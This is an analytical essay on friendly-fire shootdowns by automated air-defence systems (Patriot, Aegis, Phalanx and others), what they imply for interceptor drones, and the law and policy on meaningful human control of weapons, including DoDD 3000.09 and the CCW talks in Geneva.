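During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent, at about 5,500 metres, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew.

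The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into a Patriot crew's firing on the aircraft. A symbol on the crew's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

The first error was in the software, which classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

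The crew's check couldn't correct this error, because it only repeated the IFF query, and the software had already counted the missing answer as a sign of a missile. The crew needed information from a different source, but the battery had very little. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

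The aircraft's IFF had probably lost power, a fault the cockpit might not have displayed. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it, which the board counted as a contributory factor. Loading them would have saved the Tornado only if its equipment could still respond in that mode despite the fault.

More time would probably have prevented the shootdown. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting is hard to justify to people who think a missile is about to hit them, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

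The board found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. It named eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the planning of aircraft routes. The Register (2004) quotes a harsher official account, which referred to "inexperienced US troops". The inquiry summary says the crew were fully trained, but to recognise generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms. This matters for interceptor crews because more of the same training would not have helped.

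### The F/A-18, eleven days later

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, The Register reports. The fullest explanation is in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years.

The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the attack, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. These are the consent and veto arrangements described in the previous section. After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted each target checked again before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready.

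Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. He either didn't know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

The missile flew towards a target that didn't exist. Near the expected meeting point, it switched to its own seeker, which found the F/A-18. Hawley doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had attacked an aircraft.

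The standby rule was meant to add a human decision. The director understood the order "ready" as a step before the decision to fire, but in the system it authorized firing. Hawley does not give the interval in seconds, but its length hardly matters because nobody knew there was a decision to make.

An operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so, judging that he had enough evidence at the time. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. The criticism does seem unfair, because the director first had to realise that his order to prepare had launched a missile.

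### Nine successes and two wrong shots

Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense. Eight of these engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did. The crews' trust in the software helped them do this, but it also led them to fire at the Tornado.

The error rate can look high or low depending on what one counts. Hawley counts two attacks on friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile, and the Defense Science Board estimates that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the system made about one fatal mistake per million observations. This is a real case of the rare-target problem, which was illustrated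 earlier with assumed figures.

The board thought largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to Iraq. Hawley traces the mismatch to Safeguard, an American defence of the 1970s against nuclear missiles, from which engineers adapted the automatic mode. Safeguard was designed to fight at the edge of space, while the Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are more ambiguous. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft even then.

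The Defense Science Board also lists a case of the opposite mistake, in which an American aircrew fired on a Patriot battery because they mistook it for an enemy battery.

#### More control, or better crews

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also called for a better shared picture of the airspace, safe return corridors for aircraft, and repairs to the encrypted IFF, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

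Hawley agrees that crews must question the system but is much less confident that they can. Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked how anyone could stay vigilant through a day of boredom and be ready for one minute of panic. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" among crews and asked for the study that Hawley's laboratory began in 2004.

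Army instructors now show crews incidents like those of 2003 and teach them to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017 the courses were not substantially longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient. Hawley reports that in tests of new software, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. He had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some interest in being proved right, but the inquiry into the Tornado shootdown independently found faults in the crews' training.

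Tighter control also had a drawback. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force required its specific approval for every Patriot launch, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule effectively ended the Patriots' role in the war, though by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how armed forces buy weapons and develop software contribute to such accidents before any crew uses the system. Its four cases include the Patriot shootdowns and an older accident in which the machine's data were largely correct.

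### Iran Air 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system linked its radar, computers and missiles. The airliner had taken off about seven minutes earlier from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

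The ship's recordings show an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian IFF code, but crew members in the control room reported an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The operator who reported a military code had probably picked up the reply of another aircraft at Bandar Abbas. The large displays didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare successive altitude figures on a smaller screen during a gun battle with Iranian boats.

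The crew of the Vincennes tried to check the aircraft's identity by sending radio warnings, which the airliner never answered, and by looking for the flight in a timetable. The inquiry concluded that stress may have played a major part in the mistake, as may the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit an attack they expected. A nearby American frigate, the Sides, tracked the same airliner, and its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat. This suggests that a few more minutes might not have helped the Vincennes unless somebody had reread the altitude.

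The expectation of an attack came from an incident in May 1987, when Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the American frigate Stark, which had not fired at the aircraft that launched them. Holding fire when in doubt can therefore also be a fatal mistake, and commanders who judge crews only on wrong shots will push them towards failing to fire when they should.

### Flight 752, January 2020

Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, and its air defences were expecting retaliation. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that the operator of a mobile missile launcher mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. He said the operator had ten seconds to decide and couldn't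 reach his superiors because communications had failed.

Iran's civil aviation investigators published a timeline in which the operator detected the aircraft about 45 seconds before he fired. He reported the target over the radio network about 25 seconds after detecting it, but the message didn't reach the coordination centre. He waited about 20 seconds for an answer, then launched a missile without the approval the procedure required. He fired again 30 seconds later. The ten-second figure may describe how the last part of the decision felt, but it leaves out most of the time in which he could have held fire.

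The launcher contributed to the error because the crew had moved it without realigning it properly, so it displayed every target 107 degrees away from its true direction. An airliner climbing out of Tehran appeared in the wrong place, on a course that no departing flight would take. The radar track alone would not have revealed the misalignment, but a call to the coordination centre might have, since others could see where the airliner really was.

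This is the clearest case of a person firing without the required consent after the link failed. Software that refused to fire without an approval code would have prevented the launch, but it would also have prevented a launch against a real cruise missile while the link was down. Iran was investigating its own forces, and Canada, which lost many citizens and residents in the crash, disputed the completeness of Iran's account. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the shootdown was planned, but it also blamed recklessness and incompetence at higher levels, which tend to be overlooked when the focus is on one operator and ten seconds.

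### The Gettysburg, December 2024

The American cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, local time. The jet was coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman, which the cruiser was helping to protect from Houthi drones and missiles. Both crew members ejected and survived.

The mistake developed over an entire evening. The carrier had launched strikes on Yemen, and the Houthis responded sooner than expected. Link 16, the network that ships and aircraft use to share positions, failed for about three hours, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Commanders also reassigned strike jets to hunt drones and missiles, which surprised the captain of the cruiser Gettysburg. As the jets returned, some radio messages went unacknowledged, and people on board the cruiser came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

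The cruiser's sensors were impaired too. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble, and the cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift came on duty while the jets were returning, and that its operators didn't know about the IFF fault.

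The jets therefore appeared as unknown objects, and the crew took the first one for an anti-ship cruise missile. Within about a minute, the Gettysburg fired one missile at each of two Super Hornets. It targeted a third but didn't fire. A military lawyer with the carrier group noticed friendly tracks where the supposed missile was, and then someone radioed the ship to stop shooting.

The power to intervene gives little protection against a weapon that needs only seconds if using that power takes minutes. The investigators found that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both missiles had left within about the first minute, so most of the delay came too late to affect the two jets, but it did leave the third jet in danger.

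The investigators called the captain's decision wrong given all the information available to him. They also described faulty equipment, weak teamwork and missed chances to intervene at several levels. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group. One Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet. Another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis system since the shootdown.

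U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives a shorter explanation: too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. It doesn't mention the equipment, so someone who read only that summary would conclude that better teamwork was all that was needed.

Kahn and colleagues' study of automation bias compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis to illustrate how an organisation's policies shape the way people use automation. The comparison is useful, but the Vincennes and the Gettysburg were both Aegis ships, and their captains decided to fire. Giving people more of the decision changes the kind of mistake a crew is likely to make.

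### Three F-15s over Kuwait, March 2026

Official findings establish very little about the most recent case. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, reported in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* also lists the three losses as friendly fire.

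The missiles may have been fired from an aircraft, although "air defences" suggests a ground launch. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on three sources, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired all three missiles. Reuters could not verify this. If this is true, the F/A-18's pilot made the mistake, and the case provides little evidence about automated classification. Without official findings on who fired and what they saw, the case can't be used as evidence for or against automation.

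### Guns that fire by themselves

Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar, is a warship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it searches for objects, tracks them, classifies them as threats or not, and fires, but a sailor can stop it. The US Navy has used it since 1980, which makes it one of the longest trials of supervised autonomy. Its range is about 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers in five seconds. In January 2024, the American destroyer Gravely used it to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away.

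Its best-known accidents have mostly happened during exercises:

| Year | Ship | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | Antrim | The gun hit a target drone, but wreckage struck the ship and killed a civilian instructor |
| 1989 | El Paso | The gun fired again at a target drone as it fell, and shells killed an officer on another ship, the Iwo Jima |
| 1991 | Jarrett | During a missile attack, the gun fired at decoy strips released by the battleship Missouri, and a few shells hit the Missouri |
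| 1996 | Yūgiri (Japan) | The gun shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target; both crew ejected |

The guns on the Jarrett, in combat, and the Yūgiri, in an exercise, both fired at the wrong object. Investigators blamed the Yūgiri's mistake on an officer who ordered the gun to fire before the towing aircraft was out of the way. The El Paso's gun followed the right object, but continued after the object was no longer a threat and had a friendly ship behind it. A late order to stop would hardly have helped in any of these accidents, because the damage followed within seconds. People could have prevented the accidents by choosing better when to switch the gun on and in which directions it could fire.

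Four accidents in over four decades do not establish a low accident rate. Navies seldom leave the gun in automatic mode when friendly aircraft are near, and there may be other, less well-known accidents.

The small area that Phalanx covers also keeps people safe. A circle with a radius of 1.5 km covers about 7 square kilometres, mostly empty sea, and friendly pilots know to stay out of it. An interceptor drone with a range of 30 km could reach more than 2,800 square kilometres, 400 times as much, and that area would contain friendly aircraft and houses. The gun's record therefore supports supervised autonomy in a small space that a crew can keep clear, but it is weak support for drones that search for targets over a whole district.

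### Causes that recur

| Case | Time to decide | The machine's error | The people's error | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | About 1 minute | Classified an aircraft as a missile | Accepted the classification, as the Army had trained them to | Probably, because the flight path was about to change |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not stated | False missile track | Gave an order that launched a missile by mistake | Only if someone had noticed the launch |
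| Iran Air 655 | About 3 min 40 s | Little; the recorded data were right | Misread altitude and identity | Uncertain; another ship judged correctly |
| Flight 752 | About 45 s | Wrong direction after poor alignment | Fired without approval | Yes, if the operator had reached the coordination centre |
| Gettysburg | Not stated | IFF and data link faults | Overlooked signs that the jets were friendly | Probably, because the jets were about to land |

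In every case, people expected an attack, and this changed how they interpreted missing information. The Patriot crew, the Iranian operator and the Gettysburg's crew all treated silence from an IFF set, a radio or a data link as a bad sign, but each silence had a harmless cause. Expecting an attack isn't an error in itself, since the Patriot crews who correctly engaged nine ballistic missiles also expected one.

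Communication failed in most of the cases, though not always because equipment was broken. The Patriot batteries received their battalion's order, but it had a different effect on the system than the man who gave it intended. On the Gettysburg, some of the crew knew that IFF was faulty, but this information didn't reach the next shift.

Training problems also recur, usually involving unusual situations rather than basic skill. The Patriot crew had practised recognising missiles but not false alarms. The Gettysburg's crew had little time to practise with the aircraft they were supposed to protect. Other causes appeared in only one case each, such as the misaligned launcher in Tehran, the standby rule in Iraq or the helicopter landing that reduced the cruiser's radar coverage. Designers can fix each of these afterwards, but the next accident will probably have some other unusual cause.

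More time helps when new information will soon arrive. The Tornado was about to change course, and the Super Hornets were about to land. More time helps much less when people have already settled on an explanation, as on the Vincennes, where a screen showed the correct altitude throughout.

### How far this applies to interceptor drones

An interceptor crew gets a second chance after launch, but it doesn't necessarily have more time before launch than the Patriot crew did. In the earlier calculation, the crew had 240 seconds to assign and authorise an attack on a propeller-driven Shahed detected at 20 km. Against a jet drone flying at 400 km/h, it had 62 seconds, almost exactly the minute that the Patriot crew had.

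#### Calling an interceptor back

"Bot", the commander of a Ukrainian interceptor crew, says in ArmyInform's *The Sting and P1-Sun interceptors and the Stormer air defence system* that his crew can recover a drone if the target turns out to be friendly or someone else has already destroyed it, whereas a missile can't be called back after launch. He says the crew can also follow a target until it has left a populated area and attack it over open fields.

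The contrast with missiles is overstated, because an operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, as Hawley's account shows. This was possible when a Patriot killed Lieutenant White, but nobody with the power to abort it understood in time what had happened. The Gettysburg's missile that missed may also have been aborted. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact", but according to Air Force Times, the jet's crew told investigators that the missile's motor burned out and that it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. These accounts don't settle whether anyone on the ship stopped it.

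Bot doesn't mention how often his crew has called off an attack on a friendly aircraft. Recovering an armed multicopter is risky, but a crew can spare the target by steering the drone into an empty field instead. That requires a working radio link and, in a head-on approach, an order within about three seconds of the target coming into view.

The interceptor's larger advantage is its camera, which provides evidence that doesn't depend on the radar track or the target's radio. The Patriot crew had only a symbol, and a second IFF query would have given them no new information. On camera, a Tornado 200 metres away looks different from a missile. Even a 3 km flight also takes about half a minute, which is long enough for a neighbouring crew to report that the target is theirs, if they know about the attack.

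A one-click engagement gives up much of this advantage, because the operator may have seen only a radar track. The Patriot missile that hit the F/A-18 also flew towards a radar track. The track was false, but the missile's seeker found a real aircraft there and the missile attacked it. Recognition software should be better at rejecting a fighter jet than that seeker was, but a friendly drone similar in size and shape to a Shahed is harder to reject.

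#### Smaller weapons, many more of them

An interceptor carries much less explosive than a Patriot missile, and the friendly aircraft it is most likely to meet are drones, so a typical mistake would destroy equipment rather than kill people. But Ukrainian helicopters, propeller aircraft and fighters hunt the same attack drones in the same airspace, and a small charge can bring down a helicopter. Falling wreckage can also kill people on the ground.

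The number of attacks offsets part of the benefit. Patriot crews fired in about 11 engagements during the 2003 war and hit two friendly aircraft. Ukraine's interceptors hit about 3,500 drones in May 2026 alone. At that rate, crews and software together could make no more than one mistake in every 1,750 hits to keep wrong hits to two a month. Nobody knows whether they achieve that.

Ukraine has kept its airspace closed to civilian flights since February 2022, so its crews have no airliners to mistake for targets, as happened with Iran Air 655 and Flight 752. Countries with open airspace don't have this protection. The American Merops interceptor has already gone to Poland and the Middle East, where airliners and military aircraft fly in the same airspace. Experience in Ukraine could therefore make interceptors look safer than they would be near a busy airport.

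It is unclear whether interceptor crews are worse trained than Patriot crews. SkyFall wants to automate because skilled pilots are scarce, but Hawley calls it a common myth that more automation requires less expertise. In his experience it often requires more, because operators must understand what the software is doing well enough to notice when it goes wrong. SkyFall and Hawley can both be right, because learning to select a target and press Start takes much less time than learning to fly a chase, but learning to recognise a false lock may take as long as before.

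Bot says three interceptors sometimes go after one drone, with two waiting in case the first misses. This raises the chance of a hit and gives the later crews a little more time to look at the target. But if the first crew has mistaken a friendly drone for an enemy one, the others may take its attack as confirmation. Bot also describes a friendly competition between units to be first to a target and to lead the monthly count. A crew that correctly breaks off gets no credit in a ranking by hits, and the Patriot inquiries show how training and habit can favour firing early even when nobody intends it.

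#### What an interceptor accident record would need

The official Ukrainian totals quoted earlier count enemy drones hit, but not friendly aircraft hit by mistake or civilians hurt by a stray interceptor or its wreckage, so they can't show that such accidents are rare. The best-documented pursuit of a wrong object is still the one in the Valkenburg tests, and it harmed nobody.

Investigators of an interceptor accident could have better evidence than the Defense Science Board had in 2004, when it often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The camera records what the software tracked, and a log could show when the crew saw it, what they ordered and whether the order arrived. But if the crew lost the video link, the only complete recording may have been on the drone that exploded. Investigators would then need the launch station's records of the radar track, the radio messages and the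 last picture received, which together might at least show whether anyone had a chance to stop the attack.

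## What law and policy require of human control

No rule in the law of armed conflict expressly requires a person to approve each shot. Its rules on attacks are the same whether a pilot or a program steers the interceptor. Explicit demands for human control come from national policy, the Red Cross, campaigners and proposals for a United Nations instrument that states have not yet written.

By law, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). For Ukraine and Russia, the detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that both have joined. The protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary in offence or defence, so shooting down a drone counts as an attack.

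### Attacking an aircraft with nobody aboard

Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may aim only at military objectives. An attack drone on its way to a target is clearly one, and so is a decoy sent to wear down the defences. Since neither carries people, nobody has to judge whether someone aboard is wounded or trying to surrender, which is perhaps the hardest judgement to automate in attacks on soldiers.

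If the object isn't an enemy drone, it may be legally protected, as airliners and medical helicopters are. This rule exists to protect civilians and doesn't cover friendly fighters, so a crew that shoots down its own side's jet by mistake hasn't necessarily broken it. Most of the mistaken attacks in the previous section were of that kind, and preventing them is mainly a matter of policy.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. With an interceptor, the harm would come from wreckage, a Shahed warhead that survives the collision, or an interceptor that misses and falls. The Protocol doesn't limit the rule to the enemy's civilians, so defenders should count harm to people in their own towns. Lawyers disagree about whether saving civilians is itself a military advantage, but destroying an armed drone certainly is.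 An interception over a crowded town would be hardest to justify if the drone was about to leave anyway.

Precautions matter more in practice. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel the attack if the target turns out not to be military. One possible precaution is to wait. "Bot", the crew commander quoted earlier, says his crew can follow a drone until it is over open fields. A Geran-2 at 185 km/h crosses a town 3 km wide in 58 seconds, and a multicopter capable of 350 km/h can follow it for that long. A jet drone at 500 km/h crosses the town in 22 seconds, and the multicopter can't keep up, so the crew has to attack where the two paths meet. Waiting may therefore be feasible against some Shahed models but not others.

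"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so the law may require less checking from a crew with one minute than from a crew with an hour. But the duty also binds the people who plan the attack. A commander who knows that crews will have only seconds has more reason to prepare beforehand, for example by setting up safe corridors for friendly aircraft and sharing flight plans.

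The duty to cancel is harder to apply to software. An attack must be cancelled when it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, and this can't become apparent to a person if nobody is watching the camera. On one reading, software can fulfil the duty by rejecting anything unlike a Shahed. Another reading is that the duty falls on people, so a state that leaves them out of the final approach has made it impossible to fulfil. The drafters of the 1970s did not settle this. In 2019 states agreed in UN talks that accountability can't pass to a machine. Somebody must therefore answer for a wrong hit, but the agreement doesn't specify how closely anyone must watch.

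Interceptors that fail to explode remain dangerous after the raid. Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, obliges states to record their use of explosive ordnance as far as practicable and to clear what is left after the fighting. Ukraine's interceptors hit about 3,500 drones in May 2026. If each hit took two attempts, another 3,500 interceptors missed. If one miss in 20 left a live charge on the ground, a figure chosen only for illustration, 175 charges would remain from that month. Crews could record an interceptor's last known position, but jamming may have made it inaccurate.

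### Three accounts of meaningful human control

Additional Protocol I also obliges states, under Article 36, to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Article 36, a British organisation named after that provision, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it criticised British policy on autonomous weapons.

The argument for human control starts from two claims that most governments would accept. A weapon that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. The advocacy group Article 36 later listed what control would need: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to act in time, and someone who is accountable. An interceptor's confirmation button can work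 perfectly and still leave the user without accurate information or a chance to act in time.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in 2018. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** its actions can lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts their own moral responsibility for its effects.

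The tracking condition covers a crew's reasons for sparing friendly aircraft and keeping wreckage off houses, as well as hitting the right object. An interceptor that recognises Shaheds perfectly but has no information about the town below can spare friendly aircraft but cannot act to keep wreckage off houses. At Valkenburg, the steering program treated a bird as it would have treated the target, so it failed the condition in that run even though operators had switched the program on.

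The tracing condition excludes people who have authority over a system but don't understand it. By this standard, the tactical director whose order launched a Patriot missile by mistake in 2003 did not have meaningful control of the weapon.

Neither condition requires a person to act in the last seconds, so a commander could satisfy both by setting good limits an hour earlier. Giving an operator a button doesn't guarantee that either is met. The account is therefore useful for fast weapons, but it sets no standard for how reliably the system must respond to human reasons. A program that attacks one friendly drone in 1,000 and a program that attacks one in 50 both respond to those reasons to some degree.

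In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed more practical limits. It called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example to places without civilians. It also wanted people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time. The coalition Stop Killer Robots similarly wants to ban weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control, and to restrict the rest, Anews reports. Under both proposals, a predictable interceptor that attacks only drones would be legal but regulated.

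#### Whether the phrase helps

Critics object that "meaningful" has no agreed threshold, so two governments can both support "meaningful human control" and permit very different weapons. Supporters reply that courts and military lawyers already apply words like "feasible" and "excessive" case by case. That is fair, but lawyers have had decades of practice with those words, and interceptor crews need guidance now.

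Related terms have the same problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights in use. An article in War on the Rocks rejects the phrase human "in the loop" because it suggests continuous supervision that even many conventional weapons lack. The article instead emphasises the judgement of the person who authorises force before launch. This describes guided missiles well, but an interceptor with a working video link can allow a second judgement after launch. If a standard covers only the judgement before launch, designers have no reason to preserve the later one.

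A more serious objection is that the phrase can obscure who is responsible. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An operator with half a second to confirm a target could be in that position, because the company that trained the detector and the commander who assigned ten drones to one person could both say that the operator had confirmed the target. The tracing condition offers some protection because it depends on whether the person understood the system, but an inquiry would have to apply it to designers and commanders as well as to the operator.

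### The American directive, read closely

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that does not use the word "control".

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how to get such a weapon approved. Officials often describe the directive as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* states that he was wrong. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (2026), the Pentagon has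 since made a similar claim, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, needs neither approval. It remains semi-autonomous even if software finds and tracks the targets, times the shot and steers the weapon to impact.

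#### The exception for fast or massed attacks

Some autonomous weapons also escape the senior reviews. The exception most relevant to interceptor drones covers weapons that meet all of these conditions:

- an operator supervises the weapon
- its targets are materiel, meaning equipment rather than people
- it provides local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks"
- it protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

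A Shahed raid could easily be both time-critical and a saturation attack. The exception removes only the senior reviews, so the rules on testing, training and legal review still apply.

The exception less clearly covers the defence of a city. An air base is an installation with personnel, and a staffed power station probably is too, but a residential district doesn't obviously count. The 2023 text allows networked defence in which the weapon isn't at the installation it protects, which suits interceptors because crews launch them from outlying sites. But the directive doesn't define "local", and the word may not fit a network that intercepts drones across a whole region.

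Some interceptors might also not meet the definition of supervision, which requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator whose radio link has failed can't do this, and in a head-on approach even a working link leaves very little time to do it. A manufacturer that calls such a drone "operator-supervised" would need evidence that orders to break off arrive early enough.

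The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from selecting new targets themselves if they lost communications. The 2023 version omits this rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. The newer version also requires any weapon that can't complete an engagement within the commander's intended time, area and other limits to stop or request operator input. A drone that loses its link may therefore continue towards a target its operator selected, as long as it stays within those limits.

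The directive protects friendly aircraft more than the rule of distinction does. It treats any use of force against something the operators didn't intend to hit as an unintended engagement. Designers must reduce these to "acceptable levels", but the directive gives no number and adds that reducing them doesn't mean never engaging targets. This is reasonable, since refusing to fire can also kill people, but it lets whoever approves the weapon decide what rate of false locks is acceptable.

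In 2023, the definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human" before "operator" (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The change drew much notice but matters little, because the document containing the definition also defines an operator as a person.

#### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, citing the rapid development of AI (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

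In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could increase friendly fire. He raised the risk, which ordinary testing might miss, that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally's aircraft or civilians, in the hope that the ally would then close its bases to American forces. The enemy could use jamming, spoofing or decoys to do this. Gallego asked what would prevent such incidents, but his letter is not evidence that any have happened.

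Approval of counter-drone weapons has meanwhile become faster. A memo of 28 September gives lawyers ten days to review a weapon once they have the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* (2026). The military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. How this rule affects AI-guided interceptors depends largely on whether retraining the detector counts as a material change. The fog experiment showed that training that improves detection in one condition can weaken it in another.

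*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction". Commanders are also supposed to weigh the risk of using the weapons. But an official who refuses a request must explain why in writing, and refusals are easier to count than the accidents they prevent. The memo does not change the rules for using the weapons, so it puts pressure on the people who approve them rather than on crews in an engagement.

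### What states agreed in Geneva

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible instrument. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

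The drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This could let states require less supervision over empty sea than over a city, which is sensible for air defence, but states would still have to agree on what each context requires. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that some participants in discussions early in 2026 complained that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. One delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow context-appropriate human control. The experts' 2023 report had already listed limits on target types, duration, area and scale, similar to the ICRC's, as ways to comply with the law.

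During the March 2026 session, the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW members among them, slightly more than half of the membership. However, under the consensus rule, a single member can block a decision.

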